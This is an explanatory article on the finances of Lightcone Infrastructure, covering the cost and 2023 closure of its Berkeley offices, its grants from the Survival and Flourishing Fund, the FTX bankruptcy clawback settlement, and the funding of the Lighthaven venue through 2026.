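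In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. The offices cost about $110,000 a month: $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Lightcone's staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year.

At that rate, 20 months would have cost $2.2 million. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months and estimated the full cost at closer to $3 million.

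### SFF's grants to Lightcone

SFF had supported LessWrong since 2019. The amounts below come from SFF's cumulative list and include contributions from every donor in each round.

| Round | Recommended | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $260,000 | For LessWrong |
| 2020, first half | $430,000 | For LessWrong |
| 2021, first half | $1,055,000 | For LessWrong |
| 2021, second half | $880,000 | $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation |
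| 2022, first half | none | |
| 2022, second half | $1,000,000 | |
| 2023, first half | $1,733,000 | |
| 2023, second half | $410,000 | |
| 2024, outside the rounds | $1,920,000 | $200,000 of it for prototype controls built into AI chips |
| 2024 | $513,500 | |
| 2025 | $661,000 | Plus up to $650,000 to match other donations |
| 2026 | $3,189,000 | $3,011,000 from Dustin Moskovitz; plus up to $493,000 in matching |

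The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already advanced $400,000 of the late-2022 grant as a Speculation Grant.

SFF made two of these grants, worth $1.88 million together, while the offices were open. Even if Lightcone had spent all of that money on the offices, other donors would have had to cover more than a third of the cost. Lightcone dated the whole $1 million grant to November 2022, when the offices had four months left and about $440,000 in remaining costs. Most of that grant must therefore have gone to other work or to bills Lightcone already owed.

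### Habryka's role in SFF's system

Lightcone helped build the grant system that funded it. It developed the S-Process software with SFF, and Habryka designed Speculation Grants with Andrew Critch. Habryka's late-2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, describes SFF as strict about conflicts of interest. Historically, about half of SFF's Recommenders could not recommend money for Lightcone, mostly because they were friends with the staff. If six Recommenders had equal shares of a budget and three had to recuse themselves, Lightcone could receive at most half the budget, even if all six thought highly of it.

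SFF has not published who stood aside in the second 2022 round, or any similar rule for Speculation Grants. Each Speculator had a $200,000 limit, so the $400,000 advance needed at least two of them. SFF does not name them, and nothing in its records shows that Habryka was one. The advance did not increase Lightcone's total, because the panel later recommended more than twice that amount.

### Lightcone's income in 2022

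SFF was the smallest of Lightcone's three main donors that year, according to a list of income Habryka posted in the online discussion of the offices' closure.

| Donor | Amount | Share | Dates on Habryka's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million | 47% | August |
| Future Fund | $4.0 million | 42% | February, August and November |
| SFF | $1.0 million | 11% | November |

Separately from SFF, Tallinn also lent Lightcone about $16.5 million to buy the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and another $3.3 million to renovate it. The property secures the loan. The interest is about 5%, or $1 million a year, which is as much as SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2022.

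In 2023 Lightcone published a breakdown of a year's spending, which totaled $10.5 million. The renovation took $6.25 million, the offices and related leased properties $2.25 million, LessWrong $1.2 million, and administration and smaller projects $800,000. The construction loan covered $3.3 million of the renovation. If SFF's $1 million had been spread proportionally over the remaining spending, about $410,000 would have gone to the renovation, $310,000 to the offices and leased properties, $170,000 to LessWrong, and $110,000 to administration and smaller projects. These amounts are only a rough guide, since Lightcone did not divide its money that way.

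Habryka's later remarks suggest that SFF's money went more towards the hotel. He wrote that SFF and Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the roughly $3 million in renovation costs that the loan did not cover, but he did not say which SFF grants he meant. He linked the Future Fund's money mainly to the offices and the two forums.

### Why Lightcone closed the offices

The offices closed on 24 March 2023. Lightcone had planned to move them to the Rose Garden Inn, so it would probably have left WeWork anyway, but Habryka and Pace no longer wanted to run the same kind of office in the new building.

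Habryka believed in the offices because he thought the community they served was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He began to doubt this before FTX failed. In October 2022 he wrote a long list of worries, including that people concerned about AI risk had done a lot to speed up AI development, and that much safety research was hard to distinguish from work that simply made AI more capable. He also feared that the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people.

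The collapse of FTX deepened his distrust. He saw it as an extreme case of the carelessness about honesty that he thought was common in the community. By January 2023 he thought Lightcone was too likely to be doing harm to justify the effort and money.

Pace also thought running two sites would take up too much of the team's time, and he had seen few new collaborations between people who did not already know each other. He regretted that over the previous year he had chosen whom to invite mostly by their standing in effective altruism. One sign of good standing was major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX.

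Neither of them gave lack of money as a reason, but it may still have mattered. Habryka later wrote that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and was in the red until about the third quarter. The October list is the best evidence that the doubts were real, since he wrote it before the Future Fund collapsed, but he did not propose closing the offices in it.

Some readers praised Lightcone for being willing to end a large project over doubts about its value. Others disagreed with the reasoning. One suspected that most projects like a shared office do little good or harm, and wanted their effects evaluated more carefully. Pace had interviewed 16 people who used the offices and learned of benefits he had not known about, but he mainly asked how the closure would affect them.

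Pace had criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism and the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Another reader, who had been a philosopher at Oxford when the movement began there, thought the blame was misplaced because both had helped build the parts of the movement that worked well, such as global health charities that had saved many lives. By Lightcone's own account, it was the AI risk community in the Bay Area that might have made its central problem worse.

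### What replaced the offices

Lightcone changed the Rose Garden Inn's name to Lighthaven and runs it mainly as a venue for conferences and residential programmes. Habryka wrote in 2023 that owning a building would help Lightcone create a more separate culture that bad actors would find harder to exploit. The offices had committed Lightcone to supporting a fixed group of people, whereas many people come to Lighthaven for a weekend or a few weeks, and Lightcone can invite a few to stay longer. By late 2024, only six people had a long-term place there.

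Habryka estimated that the building would cost about $1.15 million a year for 20,000 square feet, compared with $1.2 million for 14,000 square feet on two WeWork floors. But he assumed the property would gain 5% in value, or about $950,000, each year. Without that gain, the cost would nearly double. A reader who had been looking for offices in Berkeley pointed out that WeWork was an expensive comparison. An ordinary lease on 20,000 square feet would cost $780,000 to $900,000 a year, before utilities and services.

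Event fees have since made up much of the difference. Lighthaven took in about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025, and its annual shortfall after interest fell from about $800,000 to $400,000. Habryka thought that the purchase had probably been worthwhile, but that nobody would have risked funding it without the optimism that FTX's money had created.

### The claim for FTX's money

A clawback can cover gifts the recipient has already spent on good work. In 2023 Habryka thought there were good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million. He wrote that they might ask for up to $4 million, but he did not know whether they would ask at all. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sued for about $5 million, made up of the $4 million in grants and a $1 million deposit that FTX had put up while Lightcone was buying the hotel.

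Habryka replied in 2024 that Lightcone had spent almost all the grant money before FTX collapsed. Lightcone had never owned the deposit, which was still with the company that had held it during the sale. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Lightcone's contacts at FTX were no longer there to collect the money. Lightcone had offered FTX's bankruptcy estate a settlement of about $700,000, apparently out of about $900,000 in assets and cash, but the estate rejected it without a counter-offer.

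Habryka admitted that he had not answered some of the estate's letters in 2023. Every lawyer he consulted had advised him to wait, but he came to think this was a mistake. He had also asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF did not say whether its 2023 money was for that purpose, and according to Habryka, the money was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

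One reader asked why Lightcone had not volunteered to return the grants. Two charities in the Effective Ventures group had paid the estate as much as they received from FTX in 2022. Habryka said he would probably have done the same if Lightcone had had the money.

The discussion then turned to whether the law was fair to charities. Habryka wanted a 1998 US law that protects some donations by individuals to cover companies too. Another reader answered that the law does not protect gifts made with intent to defraud creditors, so extending it would not have helped in a case like FTX's. This reader also thought the victims deserved some repayment, since Lightcone had at least got some use out of the money and the victims had got nothing.

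#### When did the last payment arrive?

Habryka's income list shows $1.5 million from the Future Fund in November 2022, the month the fund collapsed. But a reader who cited the estate's complaint gave six transfer dates, from 3 March to 3 October. Habryka called the timeline roughly accurate but had not checked each date.

The totals suggest that the November date is wrong or refers to something other than the transfer, such as when Lightcone recorded the money. His list adds up to $4 million only if it includes the November entry, and he later said Lightcone had received that amount. If the complaint covers all the transfers, the last of that money had arrived by 3 October. The November entry is for $1.5 million, which is also the amount he thought Lightcone might owe, but he did not connect the two.

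#### How the case ended

Lightcone settled in 2024. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. If Habryka was counting only the $4 million in grants, Lightcone paid about $2 million to the estate and $600,000 to lawyers.

Tallinn and SFC, a company linked to SFF, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Part of this was an advance on future grants. Tallinn planned to pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million. SFF lists a $1.72 million grant to Lightcone in 2024, made outside its usual rounds. This may be the settlement money. If so, one of Lightcone's largest SFF grants went mostly to FTX's creditors.

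The arrangement also means that SFF's published figures can overstate what Lightcone receives. For 2025, SFF listed a 25% match on up to $2.6 million of other donations, worth up to $650,000. Lightcone told donors that the real rate would be 12.5%, worth at most $325,000, because Tallinn was keeping back the other half.

### After Open Philanthropy withdrew

By late 2024 Lightcone had also lost its largest donor. Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it because Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would not accept recommendations to do so. Habryka attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation and a decision to stop funding "rationality community building", the kind of work that grew up around LessWrong. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker later wrote that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone.

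SFF was now the only one of Lightcone's three main donors left, and Tallinn was paying only half of what SFF recommended. Habryka therefore estimated, very roughly, that Lightcone had kept a sixth of its 2022 funding. This estimate weights the three donors equally, but measured by what they gave in 2022, half of SFF's share was only about 5%.

Lightcone cut its annual budget from about $8 million to $3 million and sought donations from individuals. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023. In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It postponed that year's $1 million interest payment on Tallinn's loan. In 2025 it made the payment with help from new SFF and EA Infrastructure Fund grants, so some of Tallinn's giving probably came back to him as interest.

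In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2 million for the next year and would probably close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), has recorded $1,457,155.

Moskovitz, whose foundation had turned Lightcone away, then returned as a donor in SFF's 2026 round. SFF lists $3,011,000 from him for Lightcone, the largest sum from either donor to any group in that round. If he pays it in full, it will cover about 18 months at the $2 million a year that Lightcone said it needed.
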